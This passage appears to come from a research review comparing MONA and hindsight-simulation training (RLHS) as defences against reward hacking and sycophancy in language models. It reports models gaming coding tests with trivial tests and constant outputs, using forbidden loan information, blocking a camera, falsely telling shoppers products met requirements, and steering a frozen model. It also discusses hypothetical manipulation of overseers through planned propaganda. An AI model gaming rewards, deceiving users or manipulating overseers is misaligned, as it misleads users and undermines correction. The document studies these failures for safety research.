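After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty made the cheating worse, although the penalty for the eight extra characters in a real sort was only 0.016 points. Later in training, the cheating programs ignored their input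 and returned a constant.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got more of the reward they were trained on, but the MONA models' programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models also tried the multi-step hack during training, but training didn't reinforce it. They could still have hard-coded the expected answers into the program, because that takes only one step and MONA does nothing to discourage one-step hacks.

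This is good evidence about the effect of the horizon, because the two methods differed in nothing else. It is weaker evidence that MONA can teach a model something difficult, because the model already had the ability and had been told to hide it.

### Two other tasks, and ordinary chat training

In a loan application task, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to base decisions on information it was supposed to ignore. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and it performed about as well as possible without that information.

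The third task is a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. MONA, with approval calculated from a policy that already played the game properly, never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues found that longer horizons made cheating more common, but that the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when they added noise to the approval.

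None of these experiments trained a chatbot on user feedback. A follow-up, *MONA three month later*, says that MONA is quite similar to standard RLHF, which in one sense already avoids multi-step reward hacking. MONA adds the option of optimising some reward from the environment over a limited horizon and relying on approval beyond it.

The important question for a chatbot is therefore who approves its replies. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot got its approval from the users it was advising, including the 2% who wanted encouragement to do harm. An overseer outside the conversation might have judged those replies very differently.

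### How immediate ratings reward false optimism

Liang and colleagues begin with a shopping chatbot. A customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot had information showing that none of the three on offer had it. After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot told the customer that two of them did. A customer who believes this leaves happy and learns at home that it was false.

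The trouble is that an immediate rating contains a prediction. The customer doesn't yet know whether the purchase will work out, so the rating depends on what they expect, and the chatbot has just influenced that. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing the conversation:

V_foresight = E[ EU(s, z) ], where s comes from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

V_hindsight = E[ EU(s, z) ], where s comes from the simulator's beliefs P_W(s)

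Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, s is the state of the world, such as what the television can really do, and EU is how well things are expected to go for the user from then on. The chatbot can change z, including what the user believes about the television, but it can't change the simulator's estimate of the facts as long as the developer leaves the conversation out of the prompt used to make that estimate.

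In the shopping task, the customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,600 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000 gets 0.625.

Suppose the chatbot's false claim leaves the customer 90% sure that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer thinks it is the cheapest one that does. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1. After the honest reply, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0 by either measure. If both replies are equally likely, the gradient for the lie is 0.25 × 0.8 = +0.2 with foresight and 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 with hindsight.

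Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) puts this into practice without changing the training algorithm. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator judges the service only after that.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator of outcomes, and collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each of three settings. In the shop setting, they trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises a reward model's scores. Training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised the utility to +0.18. With DPO, the average utility was −0.51 for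 immediate ratings and +0.18 for hindsight ratings.

The simulator didn't need to be especially good. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of +0.12. In restaurant recommendations and course advice with Llama 3 8B, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility.

The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight, with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

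| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost identically. A company that compared them in a live test using immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

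This is stronger evidence than a purely simulated result, because both chatbots had learned from simulated ratings and the difference still appeared with real people. But the study was an easy case for hindsight, because the researchers generated the chatbot's answers in advance and assigned participants their requirements, and a single fact determined whether a purchase was good. Advice about a marriage or a career rarely has such a fact to check. The method's effect on sycophancy outside the shop was small. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

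Hindsight also corrects mistaken beliefs better than it corrects changed preferences. Liang and colleagues define utility using fixed user preferences, so a simulated future would help someone like Bob the conspiracy theorist only if the evaluator judged that future by his original preferences.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a way to address sycophancy, a single-step problem, but argue that hindsight feedback can cause multi-step reward hacking. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep approval based on foresight and deal with sycophancy by other means, such as giving raters better tools for judging difficult work.

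The researchers tested this concern in the loan task, where the model first summarised an application and then decided on it. They kept the horizon at one step but changed the source of the approval for the summary. A frozen model, which training didn't update, read the summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the forbidden information, because it had an incentive to steer that model even though it had none to cooperate with its own later self.

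RLHS has a similar structure. The chatbot replies, a simulated customer acts on the reply, and the outcome determines the rating. This seems harmless in the shop, because the chatbot is meant to steer the customer towards a cheap television that meets the requirement, and the outcome shows whether it did.

Judging by hindsight is dangerous when the simulated outcome is a poor measure of what is good for the user. Suppose the evaluator sees a simulated month in which the presenter consults the chatbot every evening and feels calm. A reply that suggests checking with the chatbot before talking to any colleagues could score highly because it contributed to that outcome.

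Liang and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the simulator's errors don't depend on the reply, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. That holds for facts about the television, but the simulated customer's decisions do depend on the reply. With enough training, a policy could learn which phrases influence those decisions, just as policies learn other quirks of simulated users.

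Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They expect those near the top to be safer and those near the bottom to earn more reward:

1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction.
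4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The model finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The overseer uses what really happened, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS seems closest to the fourth and fifth of these, but it fits none of them exactly because a simulated user acts after the reply. *MONA three month later* warns against rating outcomes predicted by a highly accurate simulator, because this restores the incentive to set up outcomes that people rate highly but shouldn't. Liang and colleagues see a better simulator as giving the evaluator more reliable information, while Farquhar and colleagues see it as bringing training closer to the ordinary reinforcement learning they want to avoid.

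The loan result supports the ranking at one point, but Farquhar and colleagues leave the rest to future work. Neither team compared the two methods on the same conversations. When a simple fact determines whether a reply helped, the case for hindsight looks stronger, because experiments have already shown the false optimism and the multi-step problem is less likely to develop.

### What this implies for next-message rewards

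Neither team studied rewards based on the user's next message. Their arguments suggest that these rewards can have both problems, but this is an inference.

Users usually send their next message before they can know how a reply worked out. The presenter's reactions, written before the talk, gave flattery a gradient of +0.1. Suppose an evaluator instead scored the replies after seeing the talk, giving the flattering one 0.1 and the honest one 0.8. The gradient would then be 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.175.

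But the message is also an outcome that the reply helped cause, so a reward based on it breaks MONA's rule that approval must not depend on what happened next.

Some messages report what happened when the user tried the advice, such as "I ran it and it crashed." A message like "thanks, that looks great" is often written before the user has tried anything. A developer could bring the reward closer to hindsight by giving more weight to the first kind. The model would still have an incentive to influence what the user writes, but it would get less reward for empty reassurance.

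### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, whose 2020 critique Farquhar and colleagues cite, doubted that the benefits of myopic training outweighed its drawbacks. His objections apply more to MONA than to RLHS because they concern an overseer who must judge a step before seeing its consequences.

One objection to myopic training is that it makes the overseer's job much harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and training finds the steps that led to it. Training AlphaGo myopically would have required someone to know the value of each move in advance. Ngo thought this requirement could have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

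Defenders replied that the overseer can have help, including from other AI systems, and so can be more capable than the model in training. The coding experiment gives some support to a weaker reply, that approval doesn't have to be a complete forecast. The scores given to the tests didn't reflect how well they covered the problem, and the MONA programs still improved. But those problems were easy, unlike inventing Move 37.

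Ngo also argued that a myopic training method needn't produce a myopic model. If approval reflects long-term consequences accurately, a model can earn it by planning for the long term. He pointed out that any approval function M has an equivalent reward for ordinary reinforcement learning:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the presenter's two-turn totals, 1.5 for flattery and 1.2 for honesty. If the best approval available on the next turn is 0.9 after flattery and 0.5 after honesty, and γ is 1, the formula gives a reward of 0.6 for flattery and 0.7 for honesty. These are the original immediate scores, so myopic training on the totals and two-turn training on the scores both favour flattery.

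The defenders agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, but they thought mistakes would matter less. In one boat-racing game, a small error in the reward led a program to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo responded that a person giving ordinary rewards could notice it too.

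Ngo's most relevant objection is that a far-sighted overseer can still be manipulated. He imagined a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book in some detail, and the predicted propaganda may persuade them. A prediction too vague to persuade anyone may also be too vague to identify a good opening. Ngo thought it possible but unlikely that manipulation might depend on finer details than ordinary plans do, in which case a rough prediction could be both useful and safe.

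This objection seems weaker for a chatbot than for a novelist. An overseer can judge that flattering the presenter is a bad idea without predicting the exact wording of the next five replies. The objection becomes more serious if developers want chatbots to pursue long plans that no overseer could outline.

Ngo also described a compromise, semi-myopia, in which the overseer sees the whole sequence of steps before approving or disapproving of each one. This makes judging easier but gives the model more chances to manipulate the overseer. RLHS is a similar compromise that uses simulated consequences, and it has much the same advantage and weakness.

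### The cost in capability and later tests

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They want to understand it before it is needed for much more capable systems.

The MONA paper proves that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. If approval instead equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and exact forecasts.

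Heath tested the grid game with approval learned by a model. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath ran most versions only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The result shows that a weak overseer can make MONA useless, but it doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat.

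RLHS has been tried in short conversations, but there seems to be no published test of MONA on a chatbot trained with user feedback. A related proposal, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), builds on Han and colleagues' work on hearts but predicts several user behaviours over several known periods instead of one reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour the policy is exploiting and count it against the reply. For example, a version of Meta's assistant that said goodbye to collect hearts might also have received fewer later messages. The developer would still have to know which of those behaviours were good for the user.
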